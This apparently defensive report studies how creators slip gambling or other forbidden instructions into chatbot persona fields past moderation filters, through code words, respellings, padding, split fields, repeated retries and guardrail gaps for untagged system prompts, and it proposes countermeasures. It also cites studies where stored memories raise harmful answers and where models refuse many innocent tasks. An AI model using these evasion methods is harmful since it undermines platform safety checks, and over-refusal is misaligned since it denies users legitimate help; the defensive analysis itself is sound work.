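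None of the defenses in the study helped much. Jian and colleagues trained three smaller models, with roughly 4 to 16 billion parameters, on 5,000 labeled posts from a real platform. The attack success rate against one model fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, while the rates against the other two rose slightly. They did not measure false positives, so we don't know whether the training made the models better or worse on harmless posts.

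Another of their experiments suggests that requiring approval from two moderators would be a more promising defense. They took rewrites developed against one leading moderator and tested them on another. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the original target, so at most 49% to 55% would have got past both. A writer who received feedback from both could presumably do better.

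### When the disguise is another real word

In English, disguising a word often produces a strange string such as "cas1no". Chinese writers can replace a character with another that sounds the same or similar, so every character in the result is ordinary. For example, people playfully write 李姐 (*Lǐ jiě*, "Miss Li") in place of 理解 (*lǐjiě*, "understand"). Chinese also does not put spaces between words, so software has to work out where the substitute begins and ends.

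*ToxiCloakCN* (2024) used software to replace words with sound-alikes or emoji and found that both changes significantly weakened detection. In *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), Guo, He and colleagues instead collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social network. All of them contain a substitution based on sound, and half are offensive. The rest are jokes and accidental errors, so a substitution alone doesn't show whether a comment is harmful.

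The best of the seven models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.672. It caught 54% of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless ones. GPT-4o caught 44% and wrongly flagged six. All these models are now old, but their errors are still informative. They rarely flagged harmless comments and often took the disguised text literally. Replacing Chinese characters with Latin letters was much less effective at evading detection. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.89 on those comments, compared with 0.57 when other Chinese characters were used as replacements.

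Asking the models to reason step by step made detection worse. GPT-4o's recall fell to 37% because it carefully explained the literal meaning. Adding a version of the comment in Pinyin (the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters) without tone marks helped. The Chinese words for "Miss Li" and "understand" both become *lijie*, so the intended word is easier to find. GPT-4o's recall rose to 50%, with three more false alarms, and Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 52% to 58%.

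Guo and colleagues note that *ToxiCloakCN* had described Pinyin as ineffective. Some of the disagreement may come from the use of different models or from the difference between machine-made and human substitutions. A platform can't assume that a defense developed for English spelling will protect its Chinese personas.

### What carries over to personas

None of these studies tested stored configurations, so applying their findings to personas is an inference. Padding should affect persona filters too, because its effect comes from the way classifiers combine evidence. One forbidden instruction in a long definition full of hobbies and childhood memories may barely change the overall score. A platform can reduce this problem by checking short passages separately as well as the whole entry, since some meanings depend on several passages.

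A creator whose entry in a persona form is rejected can change a word and save again, much like the rewriting system in *EvoHarmBench*. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users who fail a check several times. That would be harsh on someone like Rosa's creator, who might be trying to get around a false alarm. Sending an entry to a stronger check after several rejections would be gentler. The platform can also use the edit history to train its next filter. If a creator first typed "casino" and then got "kaseeno" accepted, the history contains a human disguise paired with the plain word.

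A toxicity score is a poor test of whether a chatbot persona breaks a platform's rules. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "You are great", Perspective's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. A pirate persona that swears but breaks no rule could score high, while a charming host that urges visitors to gamble would probably score low, so a platform needs a classifier trained on its own rules.

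The success rates don't apply to personas either. A disguised comment has to make sense to people, and *EvoHarmBench* rejects rewrites that seem to have lost their meaning. Only the chatbot has to understand a private persona, so heavier disguises can work, but the chatbot may miss a pun that any fan would get. So the rate for personas could be higher or lower than 80%.

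## Why are coded words harder to catch than misspellings?

A misspelling keeps part of the word it replaces. "Cas1no" still has five of the six letters of "casino" in the right places, and spelling correctors, fuzzy matching and Google's RETVec all rely on the letters that remain. If a group of gamblers calls a casino "the library" and placing a bet "borrowing a book", a persona can be described as "a friendly librarian who helps you borrow your first book". That description contains no errors or unusual characters, so no spelling corrector will turn "library" into "casino".

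A strange spelling such as "cas1no" is also suspicious in itself because few honest people use it, while plenty of them write a coded word such as "library" in its ordinary sense. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) studied slang words for opioids that also have everyday meanings. Of 492 Twitter posts from September 2022 that contained one such word, only 6.7% were about opioids. On 5,895 posts that contained a second such word, the best word-list strategy had an F1 of 0.009, which implies that more than 99% of its alarms were false. Four large language models, which could use the rest of each post, scored between 0.54 and 0.86.

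Some coded words are easier to guess than "library". TikTok users have called the pandemic a "panini", which has the same first three letters. They have also called TikTok the "clock app", which looks nothing like the original, but an outsider has a fair chance of guessing it. The surrounding text can help too. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes Roblox players who typed a short substitute after the chat filter masked their swearing. The substitute didn't look like the swear word, but the earlier messages made its meaning clear to other players.

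### How communities create and replace coded words

Coded words, often called algospeak on social media, are ordinary or invented words that a community uses in place of words it expects a platform to block. Some of the earliest evidence of how users respond to such blocks comes from Instagram, which banned hashtags used to promote eating disorders. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarizes a study by Stevie Chancellor and others of the altered hashtags that users switched to. The team concluded that the bans had made matters worse. Users had more content to view and engage with, and posts under the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community did.

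Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, then analyzed more than two million Instagram posts from a community of this kind and found that altered spellings became more common over time. Avoiding a ban may not explain all of the growth, because distinctive spellings also help a community build solidarity. The two studies show how users react to a word list, but they provide little evidence about true code words because they examined respellings.

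In interviews in June and July 2022, 19 TikTok creators who used algospeak said they learned by trial and error, or from other creators, which words seemed to get videos removed. Many began by changing a letter or two. Some believed that TikTok soon began detecting words spelled with digits and symbols, so they switched to different words. When those became popular, they expected TikTok to detect them too. A few moved on to emoji, whispering and hand gestures.

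The creators couldn't see TikTok's filter, so these were guesses about how it worked. Even so, the guesses explain why a list of coded words goes out of date. A word has to spread to be useful, but the more people know it, the more likely it is that a moderator does too. A coded word is also weak evidence that someone is breaking a rule, because the creators used coded words mainly for material they believed the rules allowed, such as sex education, jokes and videos about autism. One creator who made educational videos about sexual assault had a video removed for containing the word "harassment".

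People create many coded meanings without trying to evade a filter. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces new Chinese insults and euphemisms to online communities, films and television, news events and folk culture. Some Chinese internet users, for example, call a person "Android" to suggest that they have lower status than people with Apple phones. A filter that recognizes "Android" only as an operating system will miss the insult, whether or not the writer meant to hide it.

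### Being understood and being detected

A writer who uses more code words is harder to catch but also harder to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and had GPT-4o pick the six words in each that contributed most to its classification as misinformation. A researcher then altered one word, two words and so on up to five, starting with the most important. Repeating this with each of seven strategies, from respelling to code words, produced 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 altered statements.

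Seven language models took two tests. The detection test was to decide whether each statement contained misinformation. The understanding test was to reconstruct the original words, and an answer counted as correct if its similarity score exceeded 95%.

When the researchers replaced four words with code words, GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the statements. It still flagged more than 80% when they respelled five words in ways that produced no other real word, for instance by using digits. The table shows how many words had to change before GPT-4o-mini failed on half of the cases, as estimated from curves the researchers fitted to its results. They tested no more than five changes.

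| Strategy | Changes before detection fails | Changes before understanding fails |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling, no real word produced | Over 5 | Over 5 |
| Respelling by sound | Over 5 | Over 5 |
| Respelling as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

An appendix to the paper gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 as the number of changes at which detection of code words reaches 50%. The lower figure fits the other results better, because detection would have to rise extremely steeply to get from 50% at 3.7 changes to 80% at four.

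The curves are sigmoids, which start high, fall and then level off near zero. If d is the number of altered words, the share of readers who still understand is approximately

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − b))).

Here a sets how steeply understanding falls, and b is the number of changes at which half the readers have lost the meaning. The "majority understandable modulation" point, as Fillies and colleagues call it, is where most of an audience can no longer follow. This point depends on what the audience already knows, so gamblers who have talked about "the library" for years have a much higher b than strangers.

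If D(d) is the probability that a filter flags the text, the writer's best choice is the d that gives the highest value of

U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

With GPT-4o-mini as both reader and filter, the chance that a statement containing code words is both understood and unflagged stays very low. The model recovered a single unknown code word in only 40% of cases, and based on the fitted detection curve, it would still flag about 93% of statements at that level. The chance of both is therefore 0.40 × 0.07, or about 3%. With four code words, most statements get past the filter, but the fitted curve for understanding has fallen almost to zero. The model understands respelled words, but it flags them too.

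All seven models lost the meaning after about one code word, but detection failed only after roughly two to four. For every model, code words defeated detection with fewer changes than any other strategy did.

A model can flag a statement it can't decode because most of the sentence is unchanged, and a claim about masks with one nonsensical word in it still looks like misinformation. The understanding test was also strict, since a model could grasp the general idea and still fail by not naming the exact word. Some of the statements that escaped detection may no longer have conveyed anything false to a reader who didn't know the code, in which case it was reasonable to pass them.

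The experiment used only 20 statements, all in English and on one topic. The researchers invented the disguises themselves, and no people took the understanding test. The models' makers have since released newer ones. The exact thresholds therefore mean little for gambling personas, but the difference between respellings and code words is large and has an obvious explanation.

### Coded words in real posts

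A test with newer models and real posts found a smaller difference in the same direction. For *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. Two trained annotators marked every expression that conveyed its meaning indirectly and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. The researchers sorted these expressions into 11 classes by how a reader recovers the meaning, including respellings, abbreviations, ciphers, emoji and ordinary words that a community has given a new meaning.

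With only general instructions and four examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified 79.5% of the posts that contained a respelling, but only 56.2% of those that gave an ordinary word a new meaning. Adding descriptions of all 11 classes to the instructions raised these figures to 94.0% and 71.1%. The descriptions explained how people hide meanings in general, so they could help with words not yet on any list.

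GPT-5.4's overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.3%, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 82.2% to 83.2%. All three models tested found more of the individual coded expressions, but GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also mistook more ordinary expressions for coded ones. GPT-5.4 did worse with two of the four older, less complete classification schemes the team tried than with no scheme.

The task was to spot indirect language, whether or not it was harmful, so these figures don't measure a safety filter's recall. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using such a detector as a first screen, then having another model or a person judge whether the flagged text is harmful.

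Coded language in Chinese was harder for the models. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) presents 7,744 Google Maps reviews, some of which contain coded expressions like the one in its title. Firoozfar and colleagues tested their method on 800 of them, about half of which contained coded language. Without the descriptions, GPT-5.4 judged 58.3% of the reviews correctly, not much better than guessing, and found only 12% of the coded expressions. The descriptions raised its accuracy to 70.0%, and Sonnet 4.6's from 71.9% to 80.7%. These tests may still miss the hardest cases, because the candidates for the collection were found with the help of existing word lists and language models.

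### What a coded persona needs

A coded persona works only if the chatbot reads "library" as "casino". None of these experiments tested persona fields, but their results suggest that a creator can't simply invent a code and expect the chatbot to follow it. The chatbot has to get the meaning from its training, the stored text or the conversation.

If the word is established slang, a large model may have learned it in training, as may have happened with the eating-disorder persona that explained a community's term to Graphika's analysts. The filter then has to recognize at least as much slang as the chatbot. A small classifier trained on a few thousand personas probably won't, and a large-model judge of the same generation as the chatbot has a much better chance. But even a judge that has learned the slang meaning of "library" may still interpret it literally, because it reads the word in a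 form, while the chatbot reads it in a conversation with a visitor who wants to gamble.

A code that a small group invented last month probably isn't in any model's training data. The creator could make the persona work by explaining the code in the entry, for example by writing in the definition that the library has roulette tables, but this would also reveal the word's meaning to the judge. That helps a platform only if it checks the fields together. If it checks them separately, a tagline about borrowing books and a definition that describes roulette might each contain too little to justify a block.

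The creator can also leave it to visitors to tell the chatbot what "library" means during the conversation. The saved entry may then be harmless on its own, and even a well-informed check of it can't reveal what a visitor will add. Only a check during the conversation can take the visitor's explanation into account.

Some code words on a persona form are meant for people rather than the chatbot. A creator might put one in the name or tagline so that members of a community can find the character, then describe its behavior in plain language in the definition. The chatbot doesn't need to interpret the code word to play the character. This is another reason to check the longer fields even when a persona looks innocent in search results.

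### Can a glossary keep up?

An obvious response is to keep a growing glossary of coded words. Cui and colleagues built one with 974 Chinese terms. They gathered candidates from earlier research, comments on the social network Weibo and websites that explain slang, had a language model check each against Google results, and reviewed the entries by hand. Each entry gives a word's ordinary meaning, its new meaning and where the new meaning came from.

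They then tested several filters on 490 harmful sentences containing these terms. Perspective API caught 5.9%, and four commercial moderation services from Chinese companies caught between 0% and 26.3%. GPT-4o caught 55.8%, Qwen3-Max 85.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 91.8%. The newer models evidently recognized much of the vocabulary, so a platform that already uses one as a judge may gain little from adding a glossary of well-known terms.

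A glossary used as a word list also fails as soon as people change their words. Carpenter and colleagues simulated this by replacing the slang in 80 posts about opioids with the names of Pokémon. One word list's recall, the share of opioid posts it caught, fell from 0.95 to 0.10. Four language models, working from context alone and without any update, had an average recall of 0.59, and 98% of the posts they flagged were about opioids. Short persona entries may give the models less context to work with.

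Another way to stay current is to let the model search the web. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to look up suspicious terms before judging a sentence. It caught 92.9% of the harmful sentences, up from 62.1% for the original model and slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash. On terms the original model hadn't known, the share it caught rose from 52.4% to 94.1%. Going by their figures, it wrongly flagged only two of 134 harmless sentences.

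These results probably overstate how much web search helps. To avoid treating harmless words as toxic, the researchers included a term only if Google results revealed a harmful meaning. The test therefore left out terms whose harmful meanings didn't appear in those results, such as a code shared in a private chat group. Some of the improvement may also come from the training rather than the searches. Still, looking up an unfamiliar word takes little effort, and a platform could limit searches to entries that a judge flags as odd.

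A word list that included "library" for its coded meaning would also block every ordinary librarian persona. A glossary of coded words is more useful as information for a judge, which can check whether the coded meaning fits the rest of the entry.

### Reviewers and judges with knowledge of the community

People who study a community can recognize terms that general moderators would miss. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) hired doctoral researchers in sociology who specialized in the language of two extremist forums, one misogynist and one white supremacist. Software first picked 3,050 words from each forum that seemed characteristic of it. After seeing ten examples of each word in use, the specialists accepted 1,401 words from the misogynist forum and 399 from the other, and rejected most of the software's choices.

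Such reviewers are too expensive to check every persona. These reviewers earned $37 an hour, so at one minute per entry, a million entries would cost more than $600,000. Someone who knows one forum well may also know little about another. Specialists would be more useful to a platform if they maintained glossaries, wrote test entries and decided doubtful cases. The platform would still need a clear policy for them to apply. Two members of Carpenter's team independently labeled 2,000 posts as related to opioids, unrelated or unsure, and they agreed only moderately.

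Some of a specialist's knowledge can go into a judge's instructions. De Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to define words from the two forums, and specialists graded the answers. The model defined 44.7% of the misogynist forum's words correctly when the prompt gave only the word and a definition of in-group language. Adding detailed instructions and ten posts that used the word raised this to 90.3%. With the same help, the model defined 73.5% of the white supremacist forum's words correctly.

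The second forum used more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning often can't be worked out from a sentence. Example posts can also mislead. One word can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts used its literal meaning, so they gave the model no clue to the other one. When models had to decide whether a word belonged to the community's language at all, adding posts made most of them find more of the real terms but also wrongly accept more ordinary words.

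The misogynist forum's language shows that coded vocabularies can contain recognizable patterns. Of its 1,401 accepted terms, 570 contained one of seven word parts that members repeatedly combined. Models recognized these compounds more easily than other terms. A platform that identifies such a pattern can flag new combinations for review, much as a filter can learn a common misspelling.

The most practical way for a persona platform to use this approach may be to show the judge other entries that use the same unusual word. The judge would have a better chance of working out the code from ten characters who all invite visitors to "the library" at night and talk about odds than from any one of them. No study has tested this on personas. It would work best for public characters that share a vocabulary, and wouldn't help with a private character whose code appears nowhere else.

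A judge will also find coded words in personas that break no rules, such as a character who teaches sexual health or talks with visitors about recovering from an eating disorder. If the coded word is the only evidence, the platform can respond without blocking the persona. The Instagram team suggested leaving tags searchable while showing links to organizations that offer help, and adding recovery-related terms to the search box. A character site could do the same when someone searches for a coded word, without deciding what every creator meant by it.

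## What changes when the checked text is stored and reused?

A filter checks an email or a chat message once, and the text is then used once. A platform may also check a persona only once, but the chatbot keeps using it for months. Someone who gets a disguised persona past the filter therefore gains much more, but the platform also has time and further chances to catch the disguise, which it doesn't have with a chat message.

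### One missed check

Suppose a filter catches half of all disguised instructions to promote a casino. Someone who types one at the start of ten separate chats has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it through every time, if the results are independent. A creator who saves it in a persona field needs to get it through only once and has a 50% chance of doing so. The instruction then applies to the next ten conversations or the next ten thousand. If the character is public, most of those conversations will be with strangers.

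A single stored line can keep its influence even when much other text surrounds it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often assistants left out information that a user needed for a decision. Google's Gemini did so in 16% of cases without a stored preference, in 64% with one, and in 63% when the preference was buried in a long memory. A long memory without the preference raised the rate to 40%, so the buried preference kept only about half its original effect. Stored facts about the user, such as having left school at 15, made little difference. The test did not involve disguised text, but it suggests that a forbidden line in the middle of a long definition can still influence a chatbot.

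### Repeated attempts

Suppose a creator keeps revising a rejected entry and saving it again. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 5% and 20 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Against a word list, saving one spelling 20 times is no better than saving it once. Creators also differ in skill. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but after 20 attempts only 44% of creators will have succeeded. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern in mathematical problems and in attempts to get forbidden answers from models. For any one item, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but the average over many items shrinks much more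 slowly. Estimates of the risk from many attempts can therefore be wrong when they are based on tests with few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per item to predict the success rate after 1,000. A method that allowed for differences between items was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and a simpler one by 12.04.

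A creator who finds out which version failed can make a better guess next time, as the rewriting system did in *EvoHarmBench*, so 64% could easily be too low for a persistent creator.

In the simple calculation, a limit of three attempts lowers the chance of success from 64% to 14%. The platform should count rejections across the whole account, because a creator could otherwise start a new character after every three rejections. Someone with several accounts can still get around the limit.

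Besides training a filter on past edits, a platform can show a judge the version it just rejected. If that version contained "casino" and the new one differs by one character, the judge has a strong clue to what the odd word means.

Honest creators need some explanation when a filter makes a mistake. OpenAI, for example, lets the builders of blocked GPTs edit them or appeal. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule but not the word that triggered it, and to have a person handle appeals. Delaying each result by an hour also helps, because 20 attempts to get past the filter then take most of a day, while the wait is only a small nuisance to someone who publishes one character a month.

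### One meaning in several fields

Suppose a character called Lou pressures people into betting their wages on horses. The tagline is "Knows what's running at four o'clock", the greeting is "Payday! How much have you got on you?", and the definition says that Lou keeps asking until the visitor has put it all on. None of the three fields contains a misspelling or a coded word, and a small classifier might score them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, all below a threshold of 0.5.

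Because the chatbot receives the fields together, the platform should check them together, with each field labeled and in the order they appear in the prompt. Adding up the fields' separate scores is a poor substitute, because three mildly suspicious fields may be unrelated, and a long but innocent character description would accumulate a high total. The platform should still check short passages separately, because padding can hide one bad sentence in a long entry.

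Technical limits can also mean that a text is checked in pieces. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a filter for attempts to manipulate a model, accepts at most 10,000 characters per request. TrueFoundry's gateway, which passes text to this filter, divides longer text into non-overlapping pieces of up to 9,500 characters and blocks the request if any piece fails. A 32,000-character definition would become at least four pieces. The gateway cuts at paragraph breaks where it can, so most sentences stay whole, but the filter never checks a remark in the first piece together with one in the last.

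### What a careful review costs

A platform can afford a much better check on a stored field than on a message, because one check of the field covers every conversation that reuses it. In a hypothetical example, a careful human review of a character costs $2, which is a little more than three minutes of a specialist's time at the $37 an hour that de Kock and colleagues paid. If the character goes on to have 10,000 conversations, the review costs a fiftieth of a cent for each. If each conversation has 20 user messages and an automatic check costs a hundredth of a cent per message, checking all 200,000 messages costs $20, ten times as much as the human review.

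The advantage disappears for characters that hardly anyone uses. If a character has only five conversations, a $2 review costs 40 cents per conversation. Reviewing all three million characters that Lee and Joseph collected would cost $6 million, while reviewing only the 48,000 that account for more than 80% of interactions would cost $96,000.

When a character is saved, nobody knows how popular it will become. The platform could therefore immediately run a check that takes little compute, use a large-model judge before the character becomes public, and have a person review it after, say, 100 conversations. If the character eventually reached 10,000 conversations, only 1% of them would take place before the human review. For the most serious harms, 100 conversations is too many, so a person should review doubtful entries of that kind before the characters can be used.

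Such a wait is easier to accept when the platform delays publication. The creator can use the character privately during the checks, and strangers can't open it until the checks are finished. This wouldn't work in a live chat, because few users would wait ten minutes for each reply. Delaying publication also doesn't help with a character that its creator never meant to publish.

### Checking again

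If moderators learn in March that gamblers call a casino "the library", they can search every persona saved since January, though they can't do anything about a chat that took place then. A word search finds the personas that mention a library, and a large-model judge can pick out the few that also mention odds and roulette tables, so the platform doesn't have to send millions of unrelated personas to the judge.

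Stored personas need checking again when the platform upgrades its chatbot, as well as when new slang appears. A persona that was harmless because the old chatbot couldn't read its misspellings may work on the new one. The platform can record the filter, rules version and chatbot it used when it approved each entry, and should recheck entries with old approvals and many visitors first. Repeated checks will also produce some new false alarms, and a creator whose character has been public for a year will probably mind a false alarm more than one whose draft fails.

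An edit should cancel the earlier approval. Otherwise a creator could get an innocent character approved and change it the next day. The new check has to cover the whole entry, because a small change can reverse the meaning. If an entry says that Rosa "advises people not to bet", deleting "not" makes her advise people to bet. A filter that examined only the changed text would find nothing, since the edit added no words.

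The platform can keep the old version of the text in use until the new one passes the check. If changes take effect immediately, as they do for ChatGPT's custom instructions, the model follows unchecked text until the check finishes.

### Who wrote the system prompt?

Even a good filter can't check a persona it never receives. Some widely used tools can leave the system prompt, which contains the persona, out of the check because they are designed on the assumption that the product's developer wrote the prompt.

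OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the system first, then the developer, the user and tool output. If a product puts a persona in the system prompt, that text may therefore get more authority and less scrutiny than the same words in a chat message.

Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to run language models, offers a set of filters called Guardrails. One detects prompt attacks, which are attempts to override a developer's instructions or a model's safety training. Amazon's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that such attacks can closely resemble a developer's own instructions. For example, a bank may tell the model that it is a banking assistant, and a user may then tell it that it is a chemistry expert. To separate the two, the developer puts tags around the user's text. The prompt-attack filter evaluates only the tagged text and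 doesn't run without tags. Guardrails' other filters also check only the tagged text when there are tags, but they check the whole prompt when there are none.

AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives several reasons for skipping untagged text: the developer supplied the system prompt, the filters may already have evaluated earlier messages, and checking less text is faster and cheaper. These are good reasons for a bank that writes its own system prompt. On a character site, a stranger may have written most of the prompt. If the site's software inserts Lou's definition there without tags, the filter skips it as developer-supplied text, although the developer may never have read it. Rules files that come with someone else's code raise the same problem.

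Bedrock's Converse interface, which is designed for chat, uses marked blocks instead of tags. The table summarizes the rules in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*.

| | Part of the system prompt marked | No part of the system prompt marked |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the messages marked | Checks the marked parts of both | Checks only the marked parts of the messages |
| No part of the messages marked | Checks the marked part of the system prompt and all messages | Checks all messages and none of the system prompt |

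If a developer marks nothing, the guardrail therefore checks the whole conversation but none of the persona. The rules for messages have exceptions, since a word filter can still examine unmarked text in them. The safest course is to test the setup, and Bedrock's diagnostic output helps by showing how many characters the guardrail covered. In Amazon's example, it covered 39 of 72 because the developer had marked the user's request for songs but not the instruction before it.

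Administrators can also impose a guardrail on every request from an account or a whole organization. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes two modes that Amazon introduced when it made this feature generally available in April 2026. "Comprehensive" applies the guardrail to everything, whatever developers have tagged, and Amazon calls it the safer default for administrators who don't want to rely on developers' tags. "Selective" applies it only to tagged text, which suits products that mix already checked text with text from users. Administrators set the mode separately for messages and system prompts, according to AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding*. An earlier preview had a single setting that either honored or ignored tags, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*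 (2026).

For a site that puts users' personas in the system prompt, "comprehensive" is the obvious choice for that part, but the guardrail then has to process the system prompt at every turn. A 32,000-character definition adds up to 640,000 characters over 20 turns, and Amazon charges by the amount of text. The guardrail may also raise false alarms about the developer's own rules, since an instruction never to encourage gambling has to mention gambling. Harari, Horev and Reznitsky (2025), in *The security benefits of structuring your Azure OpenAI calls*, describe a Microsoft customer who put a list of forbidden behavior in the user's part of the prompt, where a threat detector flagged it as an attack.

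Marking only the persona and leaving the developer's rules unmarked avoids most of this, as long as every developer remembers to do it. A site could also check a persona when its creator saves it, before it enters a prompt, since AWS offers a way to run a guardrail on text without calling a model. However, the wording of a normal persona resembles an attack. Microsoft counts a user's attempt to replace the system's persona in a chat as an attack, and a persona field is meant to tell the chatbot who to be. Filters for gambling, hate or other forbidden content are therefore likely to be more useful here than a filter for prompt attacks.

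Other tools work similarly to Amazon's. Microsoft says the default filter in the older version of its Foundry service checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a mode of the AISIX gateway that removes system and developer messages before sending anything to the filter. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular character site has such a gap or closes it by checking personas when creators save them.

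### Harmless stored text can also change the answers

A persona that passes every check because it is harmless can still affect how the model responds to a harmful request. Guo, Guo and colleagues tested this in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (January 2026), using memories of ordinary life, such as hobbies, work and travel plans. They asked five models harmful questions, for example about cheating on taxes, with and without three relevant memories in the system prompt. Five different memory systems chose the memories. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96.3% of a sample of 160 answers.

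| Model | Harmful answers without memories | With memories, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%. The team suggests that the memories make a harmful request look legitimate. When the researchers added memories on a single theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly on questions about a matching subject, such as financial crime. On other subjects, the rate stayed about the same or fell.

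Two of the memory systems can also store an explicit profile of the user's personality. With GPT-4o-mini, adding the profile raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6% in one system and from 28.7% to 35.4% in the other. This is the study's closest test of a persona field, but the profile describes the user rather than the character the chatbot plays, so the result is better evidence about custom instructions than about Rosa. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the researchers asked each question on its own rather than during a long conversation.

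A short text about the user can also reduce a model's compliance with harmful requests. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models 176 harmful tasks to carry out with software tools, with or without a few lines describing the user as a project coordinator who likes films. With the biography, DeepSeek 3.2's average score for completing the harmful tasks fell from 38.9% to 32.1%, and most other models' scores fell slightly. The models also became less helpful with innocent tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 38.1% of them, up from 27.8%. A short prompt designed to suppress refusals removed the benefit for DeepSeek, which then scored above 83% with or without the biography.

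Both studies used DeepSeek's V3.2 model, so the choice of model can't explain their opposite results. The relevance of the stored text may explain them. Guo and colleagues' systems searched for memories related to each question, whereas Yildirim put the same bland biography in the user's message for every task. The difference may also arise because Yildirim's tasks involved using tools, while Guo and colleagues' involved answering questions.

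Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a step that looks for memories that might make a request seem acceptable, then reminds the model not to treat them as a reason to comply. This cut harmful answers by about 27% on average in three memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini, although one system became noticeably worse at using its memories for ordinary questions. A filter on the persona form can't do this, because it runs before anyone has asked the harmful question. During a conversation, a platform can check the stored text and the visitor's message together, and AWS's *Sample code* includes a prompt-attack check that does this.

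## How much does cleaning the text before the check repair?

A filter can clean text before checking it. This step, called normalization, converts variant spellings and characters to one standard form, so a list that contains only "casino" can match several disguised versions. Normalization usually takes several operations because each repairs only one kind of disguise.

| How the creator writes "casino" | What repairs it |
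|---|---|
| Full-width letters (ｃａｓｉｎｏ) | Compatibility normalization |
| An invisible character between two letters | Removing invisible characters |
| A Cyrillic "а" | A table of look-alikes |
| casnio | Spelling correction |
| cas1no | Spelling correction, usually |
| kaseeno | Spelling correction, sometimes |
| c a s i n o | A separate rule that joins single letters |
| library | None of these, since nothing is misspelled |

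### Compatibility normalization

Unicode includes many variants of ordinary characters, such as full-width Latin letters, which are as wide as Chinese characters. For each variant, the standard lists the ordinary character or characters it corresponds to. Software that applies Normalization Form KC (NFKC) replaces each variant with its listed equivalent, puts accents and similar marks in a fixed order, and then recombines letters and marks where it can (Unicode Consortium, *Unicode Normalization Forms*, 2026). Full-width "ｃａｓｉｎｏ" becomes "casino", and so does "caſino", written with the long "s" of old books.

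NFKC does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one because the standard has no entry connecting them. The standard treats two characters as equivalent only if they represent the same underlying character. A full-width "a" is still the Latin letter, but the Cyrillic "а" belongs to another alphabet and only looks the same. If NFKC did convert it, the Russian word "мама" ("mom") would come out half in Latin letters.

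NFKC also never changes text made up only of basic Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, so it doesn't repair "cas1no" or "casnio". It also keeps the accent in "cásino". *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, adds a step that removes accents. On a persona form, that step would repair "cásino" but also turn the Spanish "papá" ("dad") into "papa" ("potato").

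### Invisible characters

NFKC leaves many invisible characters in place, so a filter has to remove them separately. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) inserted invisible characters into 2,160 documents and tested nine detectors of AI-written text. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly, and the detectors again caught as much AI-written text as in undisguised documents. These tools detect a machine's writing style rather than forbidden content, but safety classifiers also depend on tokens that invisible characters break up.

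Cleaning also prevented false alarms. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of the human-written documents that contained invisible characters, but only 1.0% after cleaning.

### Look-alike letters

To handle the Cyrillic "а", a filter needs a table of characters that look alike. The best-known method is in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called Unicode Technical Standard 39. It reduces a text to a "skeleton" in four steps:

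1. Separate letters from their accents.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alikes.
4. Separate letters and accents again.

(Text that runs from right to left needs some reordering first.) Two strings X and Y count as confusable if

skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

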